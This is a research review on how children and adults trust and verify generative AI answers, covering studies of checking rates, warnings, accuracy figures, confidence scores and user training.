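Children question generative AI when its errors are easy to see. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) describes children who tried to guide an AI through puzzles with increasingly specific hints. The AI often still failed, and the children discussed why it might have failed and how its approach differed from theirs. They could judge the answers for themselves, but their scrutiny was prompted, because the activity was built around discussing the mistakes. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues,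 2024) describes 26 middle-school girls who at first trusted ChatGPT too much and later changed their views.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 students aged 8 to 18 built chatbots and chose, among other things, how confident each one should sound. If a student's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the software replaced the chatbot's reply with an equally fluent but false one, without the student's knowledge. The false replies stopped once the student improved the instructions.

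Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did, though the groups had only 24 and 15 students. Some of the younger students built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. The older students connected trustworthiness with being open about limits and not sounding surer than the facts allow.

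The younger students' reasoning is a clear example of the tool account. It also makes survey answers about trust harder to interpret, because a twelve-year-old who says she trusts a chatbot may mean that it works as designed, whatever she expects about how often it is right.

Older children also trust machines more for some questions than for others. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, 125 children aged 7 to 14 chose between a chatbot, a grown-up and a doctor for questions about their health, and preferred the humans. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but thought it couldn't empathise. Adolescents in *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026) trusted health AI more for finding information and for everyday routines than for some other purposes, though some misunderstood how it works. Neither study gave participants a record of the AI's right and wrong answers.

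Nobody appears to have tested whether children or teenagers notice, without being asked, that a chatbot is accurate on one subject and inaccurate on another. Ozturk and colleagues came close by using chatbots that made undisclosed errors, but the errors depended on how well the student had written the instructions, not on the subject. The experiments with robots that misname objects cover only one subject. Preschoolers can work out whom to ask about which subject after watching each person fail at something, but schoolwork seldom shows a chatbot's failures so clearly.

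A pupil who did keep a separate record for each subject could still be misled. Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *p* of questions and she notices a share *c* of its mistakes. If she takes every other answer to be right, its accuracy will look to her like

1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time in both history and chemistry. If a user knows enough history to catch nine in ten of its mistakes, it will seem to her to be right 73% of the time in that subject. If she catches only two in ten of its mistakes in chemistry, it will seem to be right 94% of the time there. She would then trust the chatbot more in chemistry, where she is less able to correct it.

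## Do people check AI answers in ordinary use?

A pupil who catches few of a chatbot's mistakes in chemistry could catch more by looking up some of its answers. Experiments are weak evidence of how often people do this on their own, because participants in a study of advice already suspect that accuracy matters. Saved conversations and browsing histories are better evidence, because nothing told those people to check except the standing notice on many chatbots that they make mistakes.

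### Questioning an answer in the chat

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT chats that people agreed to release. A language model classified each user's reply to an AI answer. Users who asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") were counted as checking the answer, and those who called it wrong or offered a different one were counted as challenging it. Users who carried on without doing either were counted as accepting it.

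In 368,644 cases, a user replied to an AI answer that could be checked, and a model classified 28.7% of those replies as checking or challenging the answer. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

So people do question AI answers when no experimenter has asked them to. Doubt may still need a trigger, since many of these challenges presumably start when an answer conflicts with something the user already knows. The figure also leaves out everyone who read an answer and stopped, because they sent no reply to classify.

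The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies of this kind, users checked or challenged the AI in at least about 71% of those replies. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Technical users may question the AI more because faulty code often fails as soon as they run it. They may also get more wrong answers. Biswas and Lin did not record whether the answers were right, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

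Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. A Claude model recorded whether users did things such as check facts or ask Claude to explain its reasoning. In the 12% of conversations where Claude produced a document, code or another finished product, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning than in the other conversations. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to check work that looks polished, but that they may also test it elsewhere or need less factual precision from it.

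Users who kept refining Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who accepted its first response. Part of that difference may come from the measure itself, because a user who questions an answer is already doing more than accepting it.

### Whether one caught error makes people warier

If people keep a track record, catching a chatbot in a mistake should make them question its later answers more. Biswas and Lin's data allow a rough test. After challenging one answer, users challenged the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. They may have come to trust the chatbot less, or their conversations may have contained more to dispute throughout.

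Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation to separate these possibilities. About 18 points of the original 25-point gap remained, so only about 6 points depended on what had just happened in the conversation. Some of those 6 may come from users repeating an objection because the chatbot hadn't fixed its mistake.

The shuffling could also hide real learning. If a mistake in the first answer makes a user suspicious for the rest of the conversation, the shuffled version contains just as many challenges, so Biswas and Lin would attribute them to the conversation instead of the mistake. Their result is consistent with what Jones and colleagues saw in students without feedback, who often resisted a false claim but relied on the assistant just as much afterwards. It doesn't establish that ordinary users do the same. Biswas and Lin also didn't follow users between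 conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone who caught an error in one conversation was warier in the next.

### Opening the source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who installed an app that recorded the web pages they visited in March 2025. Researchers reran the participants' Google searches in April and collected up to three of the links cited in each AI summary. They counted a click on a source if the next page the person had visited after the search matched one of these links.

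When a search page included an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When no summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the differences in clicking on results and ending the session remained after controlling for search wording and each person's habits. They caution that this doesn't show the summaries caused them. The method also misses clicks on a fourth or later source, or on sources that had dropped out of the summary by April. On a phone, Google might show no sources until the user tapped for more. Allowing for these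 gaps could well double the 1%, but such clicks would still be uncommon.

The rate was much higher in an autumn 2024 experiment at *The Washington Post*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* that 10,922 readers got an AI answer above the usual search results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. They opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. But many of them may have been looking for something to read, since people search a newspaper's website to find articles, and clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 points. The researchers also note that someone may click for more detail rather than to verify the answer.

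AI chat answers often contain no links for users to check. Biswas and Lin found a written-out web address in 1.3% of the saved answers that users replied to, while 32% seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority. The 1.3% may be too low, because saved conversations can lose links that were on the screen. The 32% is probably too high, because in a small check only about two thirds of the answers counted as appealing to authority actually did so.

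### What people say they do

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. In May 2025, 39 of them said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 were in between. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

About 39% said they double-check when a subject is important or high-stakes. More said they check to be sure of the facts for themselves (59%) or before sharing them (52%). The share who said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident was 79% for health, 77% for legal matters and 72% for finance, but 59% for everyday questions and 42% for entertainment. The subjects on which people want a warning may differ from those on which they check answers.

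Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. The 68% figure is hard to believe when only 14 of the 1,000 people in the other survey always verified. Participants had to say which kinds of output they "always verify", which suggests that they ought to always verify some kinds.

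In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe their habits in their own words. Of 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always". A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked wrong.

People's reasons for checking or not checking are more direct evidence of whether they use a track record. Some people checked because they had caught AI making mistakes, such as inventing references. Others had stopped checking because it had worked well for them. One wrote that after using AI for a long time, "I have become more trusting of its responses." Such experience is a good reason for trust only if the writer would have noticed the mistakes.

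These people had just answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes, so their explanations were prompted. Before mentioning mistakes, Kelley and colleagues had asked people how they felt about generative AI. Some volunteered that it was inaccurate or that they needed to verify it. This is better evidence that people judge AI's accuracy without being asked, though it doesn't show how many do.

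Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers said they checked AI output against its cited sources or independent ones, but that lack of time got in the way. The researchers had primed these workers, too, to think about the subject before they answered.

TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources* describes a survey by Merck Manuals, which publishes medical reference works, in which nine in ten people who used AI for health information said they took steps to check it. Some 41% discussed it with a health professional, and 37% looked at the sources the AI had cited. This fits the idea that people check more when the stakes are high, but a survey about health alone can't show whether the same people check less on other subjects.

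### Comparing what people say with what they do

Some surveys ask about clicking on links, which browsing data also record. The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations* reports that 26% of users in a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers said they click on a chatbot's links to verify its answers. 90% would believe the chatbot if they recognised its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognised it as untrustworthy, so the name of a source may be enough for many who don't click.

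The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* has a much lower figure, with only 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories saying they always or often go from a chatbot to the original source. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots. About 10% of people worldwide use chatbots weekly for news, so if all the frequent clickers were in that group, they would make up 40% of it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* nevertheless presents the 4% as a sign that almost nobody clicks through.

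| Kind of checking | Share of what | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Say they verify sometimes but not always (Warren and colleagues) | AI users | 95% |
| Say they check at least sometimes (Kelley and colleagues) | People who answered | 75% |
| Say they click chatbots' links to verify (The Brussels Times) | AI users | 26% |
| Checked or challenged an answer (Biswas and Lin) | Replies to AI answers | 29% |
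| Opened a cited article (Lee and colleagues) | Searches with an AI answer | 14% |
| Opened a cited source (Pew Research Center) | Visits to pages with an AI summary | 1% |

The surveys seem to contradict the records, but the first three rows count people and the last three count occasions. If someone checks each answer with probability *k*, the chance that she has checked at least one of *n* answers is

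1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ

If people had a 5% chance of checking each AI answer and received 60 answers each, about 95% of them would check at least one. Nearly everyone could therefore truthfully say that they sometimes verify answers, even if they leave 19 in 20 unchecked.

The same reasoning narrows the gap between the lowest figure in the table and the British survey. In Pew's study, about 520 people saw at least one AI summary, across 12,593 different searches. A click rate of 1% would mean roughly one click for every four people over the month, so if no one clicked twice, about a quarter of them would have clicked.

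People probably also exaggerate how often they check, since checking sounds responsible. These studies can't show by how much, because none of them includes both self-reports and records of checking from the same people.

### Whether checking falls on the wrong answers

The records may miss some checking, so a low rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The user with the hens, for example, might phone the council or look up the bylaw on another device. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked participants' browsing while they used a chatbot. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person. Those who knew more about chatbots checked no more than others, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. So how much someone checks can be a poor guide to how well they cope with an advisor's mistakes.

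It can also be sensible not to check. If an answer is wrong with probability *e*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check that would reveal the error costs *c*, checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking an answer takes £1 worth of time. If a recipe has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one wastes £2 of ingredients, the expected loss is 40p, so checking isn't worthwhile. Checking is worthwhile for advice about a medicine that has a 2% chance of being wrong and would then do £500 worth of harm, because the expected loss is £10. A user who checks only the medicine is being sensible, even though the recipe is ten times as likely to be wrong. We therefore can't infer much from what she checks about how accurate she thinks the chatbot is on each subject.

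Even when the stakes are equal, two people who check equally often can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 questions on one topic, getting 2 wrong, and 20 on another, getting 8 wrong. Someone who checks 30 of the 100 answers at random will find about 3 of the 10 errors. Someone who checks all 20 on the second topic and 10 on the first will find about 8. A log would show both checking 30% of answers, though only the second person checked more where the chatbot was less accurate.

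To see which of these users people resemble, researchers would need to know, for each topic, how often people check wrong answers and how often they check right ones. None of these datasets contains both rates. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) comes closest. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 62,557 of them as having a problem, and 79% of those as showing no sign that the user noticed.

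In conversations with more than one user message, the figure was 50%. This figure is fairer because someone who sends a single message has no chance to object in the chat. The failures include both false answers and answers that missed the user's purpose. Visible reactions were most strongly associated with software development, where Potts and Sudhof think users are often experts and mistakes are easier to verify.

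That links errors to reactions by subject, but Potts and Sudhof don't report how often users objected when the answer was right, so a user who complained about everything would look vigilant. The measures of errors and reactions also aren't independent, because the model identified failures partly from users' corrections and frustration.

The researchers also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models, and the failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%. They conclude that most failures are still invisible, but no user read the new answers, so the test can't show how people would have reacted. The lower failure rate matters more for interpreting the records, because when an AI makes fewer mistakes, each check is less likely to find one. A user who checks less often than she did in 2023 may therefore have become complacent, or she may have adjusted correctly to a better advisor.

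## Do warnings, rewards, accuracy figures and confidence scores improve reliance?

Users who have stopped checking a chatbot's answers may have become complacent, and designers, employers and teachers have tried several ways to make them more careful. Warnings give people a reason to doubt everything the AI says, and rewards give them a motive to think harder. Accuracy figures and confidence scores give them information about the advice, which might help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

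Reducing overreliance is easy, because people who ignore all advice never follow wrong advice. Improving discrimination is harder, because it means getting people to follow less of the wrong advice without following less of the right advice.

### Warnings

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a warning in four experiments with 131 people in total. In two of them, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Participants first did the task alone, then with advice in a later session.

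The researchers scripted the advice to be right about 90% of the time at first, then about 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and finally 90% again. They told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told half of them that some errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

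| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% | 40.9 points |
| Not told | 85.9% | 46.0% | 39.8 points |

These rates count every answer that matched the advice, including answers people would have given anyway. Peters and Scharlau also used d′ to compare each person's performance with and without advice. By that measure, advice helped the cautious group slightly less (0.85 against 0.89). The difference is small enough to be chance, and one of the four experiments favoured the cautious group, although Peters and Scharlau state in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance. There is better evidence that the cautious group gained less from right advice, while any protection they got from wrong advice was too small to be sure of.

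The participants heard this warning only once, before judging 216 images, and a warning that stays on the screen might work better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested one with 400 people. The participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, some good and some bad, and answered again. For some of them, a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice stayed on the screen.

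The disclaimer improved people's choices between their own answer and the AI's on the logic questions, but not on the jar questions. Perhaps this is because people can recheck an argument but can't count the hidden beans in a jar. There were only two questions of each kind, so the difference could also come from the particular questions.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than the usual explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating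 or cumbersome.

Bo and colleagues later tested a milder version, in which the AI's advice implied an answer without stating it. People became better at sticking with their own judgment on both tasks, but they took much longer and didn't become better overall at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. The researchers also tried highlighting the words to which GPT-4o had given the lowest probability, which had the least effect on reliance. A word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit as well, as with "big" and "large", so this highlighting is a poor guide to which claims are wrong.

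Most experiments on AI advice make people answer before they see the advice, which is already a forcing function. Bo and colleagues did this to get participants engaged in the problem, so their results show what a disclaimer adds for someone who has already tried the question. A chatbot user who hasn't tried it might benefit more from being made to think, or might have no answer of her own to fall back on.

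### Rewards

Marcoccia and colleagues found that small payments for accuracy led people to consult a bad AI less and get somewhat more answers right. But their AI was almost always wrong, so the experiments can't show whether the payments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave found a large improvement in this ability, but their participants got immediate feedback as well as money and were working on puzzles they could solve themselves. Motivating people helps only if they can find the wrong answers by trying harder.

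Money alone evidently isn't enough to make people rely on AI appropriately. Bo and colleagues offered bonuses of up to a fifth of participants' pay, and people still had trouble choosing between their own answers and the AI's.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied accuracy figures using transcripts of the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*. Three contestants on the show claim to be the same person, and two of them are lying. In the experiment, 545 people read five transcripts each and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own guess or switch to the AI's. They had $3 at stake on one randomly chosen transcript.

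The AI's guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers picked transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five, and told half the participants its score.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it? | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from their own guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 0 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
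| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its guesses about equally often whether it was right 20% or 60% of the time. Switching to the worst advisor's guesses left them less accurate than they had been on their own. People who knew how inaccurate it was switched less and avoided this drop in accuracy. Knowing that the best advisor was right 60% of the time made little difference, because people already expected it to be about that accurate.

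The apparent benefit of knowing the AI's accuracy is uncertain. With the worst advisor, people who knew its accuracy ended up no more accurate than people who didn't (25% against 26%). The uninformed group had started about six percentage points ahead, before anyone had seen the AI's guesses, so it had more correct guesses to lose by switching.

Some people also kept following the worst advisor after learning that it was right only 20% of the time. Random guessing among three contestants would be right 33% of the time, and each of the two contestants the AI didn't pick was the right one 40% of the time on average. Informed participants still took the AI's guess over their own on 14% of transcripts.

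The accuracy figure these participants saw described the five answers in front of them, so in one respect they had better information than a chatbot user would have. A published accuracy figure is based on other people's questions. If a user asks mostly about topics the AI is weak on, a good overall figure could lead her to follow its advice where she would do better alone.

With separate figures for each topic, she would know when to use the AI. She still wouldn't know which of its answers on bylaws were wrong, because every answer on that topic would carry the same figure. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that more information isn't necessarily better. It has to help users do something, such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones or understand a system's limits. An overall figure can help someone choose between two chatbots, or help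 someone who expects far too much of her chatbot understand its limits.

Asking adults to estimate an AI's accuracy may change how they rely on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues normally asked for this estimate at the end of the experiment. In a smaller version, reported in a footnote, they asked before people could switch, with 30 people in each group. With the worst advisor, this significantly affected how often people switched and how their accuracy changed. Asking children about informants' accuracy has made no detectable difference to whom they believe, so adults using AI may be more sensitive to the question. But this version also paid people for correct estimates, which may have contributed to the effect.

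### What a confidence score means

A confidence score can differ from one answer to the next, so in principle it can do what an overall accuracy figure can't. A score is calibrated if, of all the answers an AI marks 80%, eight in ten are right:

P(right | score = *s*) = *s*

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that is overconfident because it rains on only 70% of the days when the model predicts rain with 90% confidence.

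Calibrated scores aren't always useful. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers and gets 140 right. It could mark every answer 70% and be calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to accept. Now suppose it marks 100 answers 95% and the other 100 answers 45%, and both scores are accurate. A user who accepts only the answers marked 95% accepts 95 of the 140 right answers (68%) and 5 of the 60 wrong ones (8%), a discrimination of about 60 percentage points.

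Confidence scores can also be calibrated overall but misleading on every topic. If a chatbot gives every answer a confidence score of 80%, and is right on 95% of grammar questions and 65% of legal ones, its scores are correct on average across equal numbers of each. The user with the hens would still trust its answer about the bylaw too much.

People may not take a percentage at face value either. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The formula Nizri and colleagues used is

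felt probability = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, other researchers' estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. Nizri and colleagues raised high scores and lowered low ones to make up for this. They asked people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, or to approve a loan after seeing the chance of repayment. These decisions followed the model's predictions more closely when the scores were corrected this way, but not when the model was only calibrated. People said they trusted the model the same amount either way.

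With this correction, answers that are right 80% of the time would carry a confidence score of about 90%, so anyone who kept count would find the AI overconfident. A closer link between predictions and decisions also doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### Scores that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence scores are wrong. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in an earlier pilot had solved about 26% alone.

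On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven miscalibrated puzzles, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, its confidence was medium. The percentages below are rough conversions from the odds that Fregosi and colleagues published.

| Labels | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Discrimination | Gain in accuracy |
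|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 65% | 12% | 53 points | 20 points |
| Miscalibrated | 14% | 32% | −18 points | 2 points |

With miscalibrated labels, people were more likely to accept wrong advice than right advice. Their accuracy still rose slightly, because many more of them started with a wrong answer than a right one.

These results show that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate, but they don't show that a realistic calibrated score would raise accuracy by 20 points. "Calibrated" in this experiment meant that the label always revealed whether the answer was right, whereas one in five answers with a realistic calibrated score of 80% would be wrong. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so the puzzles may account for some of the difference.

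Over the whole session, the high and low labels were right on 8 of 15 puzzles, so anyone who knew the labels' track record would have ignored them. Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when its labels were calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the level of confidence affected their ratings more. They rated the AI's help at 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low.

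### When the user's own confidence misleads her

An accurate confidence score may not help someone whose own confidence is unreliable. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* with 703 people playing a card game. A computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the picked card and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

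The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, and the researchers varied which cards the players saw. Suppose the AI gives a 60% probability of red for two piles, one 70% red and the other 50% red. That probability is correct on average, but a player who sees a fair sample of each pile can often tell which is redder and improve on it. In one group, the researchers skewed the samples so that the redder pile tended to look less red. Players who felt surer of red were then more likely to be wrong, even though the AI's probabilities hadn't changed.

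Players in the other two groups switched to the best available guess at least 15 percentage points more often when their first guess was a different one. The researchers then adjusted the AI's scores to suit the players with the skewed samples, but this improved their choices by only about two points.

Something similar could happen with ordinary questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a chatbot that accurately reports 70% confidence in the correct answer may not persuade someone who feels certain that the ball costs 10 cents.

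### Learning to correct a score

People might learn from experience that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw a brief animation of coloured dots, an AI's judgment of which colour had the most, and the AI's confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could learn to predict whether the AI was right only from its confidence.

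Different groups saw an AI whose confidence scores were standard, too high, too low, or reversed. With reversed scores, the AI was right more often when its confidence was lower. The AI was right on half the trials, so discrimination is twice the participants' percentage accuracy, minus 100.

| AI's scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 | Discrimination, first 10 | Discrimination, last 10 |
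|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 24 points | 72 points |
| Too high | 55% | 87% | 10 points | 74 points |
| Too low | 62% | 88% | 24 points | 76 points |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | −16 points | 38 points |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence as well as they learned to use a standard AI. Reversed confidence scores were much harder, and 44% of the people shown them never learned to use them, compared with under 15% of the others.

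Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into a belief about its accuracy, *v*:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

*b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give its confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both in proportion to how far *v* was from the outcome. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. At first, the person would have taken a stated confidence of 60% to mean that the AI was right about 70% of the time, but by the end they would have taken it to mean about 32%.

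The conditions were very favourable for learning. On every trial, the experimenters asked about the AI's accuracy and then gave the answer. The scores were also so informative that an ideal observer would have correctly judged 97% of the AI's answers. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

### Training users, redesigning the screen or changing the model

Researchers disagree about where to intervene. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) makes a case for training users and proposes short lessons that contrast asking a chatbot "What should I do next?" with offering a solution and asking for criticism. It cites evidence that tutorials about a particular model can improve how well people calibrate their reliance, though these presumably need rewriting when the model changes. It also cites an experiment by Cao and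 colleagues in which five three-minute videos improved people's knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it. Those gains don't show that people got better at telling good AI advice from bad, and people who feel more capable with AI may just use it more.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, and suggests that software could detect these contradictions and highlight them for users. This is more promising than a general warning because it points to particular answers, but it doesn't help when a wrong answer has a coherent explanation. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews the same experiments, explanations by themselves made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

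Another proposal is to make models state their uncertainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that users take plain statements as confident, so a model that never hedges sounds sure of everything. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the resulting risk by multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on confident wording. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

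Researchers disagree about whether an AI's stated uncertainty should be accurate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that an AI that exaggerated its confidence could improve people's decisions. That is plausible where people take too little advice, as they did in the data Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration is risky when the stakes are high, because it also makes wrong answers more persuasive.

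Differences in feedback explain much of this disagreement. Li and Steyvers point out that if users can learn to correct for miscalibrated scores, designers can tolerate them and concentrate on other goals, such as accuracy. Users who soon see whether each answer was right, as programmers often do when they run their code, may be able to learn this. The user with the hens can't, because she doesn't find out which answers about bylaws were wrong. Calibrated scores from the model would help her most, provided they were calibrated for questions about bylaws in particular.

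### After the prompt has gone

If prompting can teach people to judge an advisor spontaneously, they should keep doing so after the prompt is removed, but there is little evidence that they do. Bo, Bhattacharya, Fregosi and their colleagues all measured reliance while people could use the disclaimer, accuracy figure or confidence label. Li and Steyvers didn't test whether any learning lasted beyond the session or carried over to another task.

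Peters and Scharlau warned participants only at the start, and the warning brought no clear benefit in the trials that followed. Participants' trust fell once the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60% and below in the middle of the experiment, and it stayed down after the advice improved. But they performed no better with the advice after the drop in accuracy than before it.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people spent four weeks judging whether information was true or false before, during and after getting help from a chatbot. They were more accurate with its help. But when they judged new items alone afterward, their accuracy fell from week to week, and it fell more steeply than their accuracy before getting help. The chatbot corrected their beliefs but did not prompt them to question its answers, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts.

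The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which school students who had attended an AI workshop were better at managing their use of a language model in a science task two days later. For example, they were better at judging whether its response was adequate and deciding whether to ask a follow-up question. The researchers assigned students by class timetable instead of at random, so the groups may already have differed in scientific ability. They didn't test whether the improvement lasted beyond two days or carried over to other tasks.
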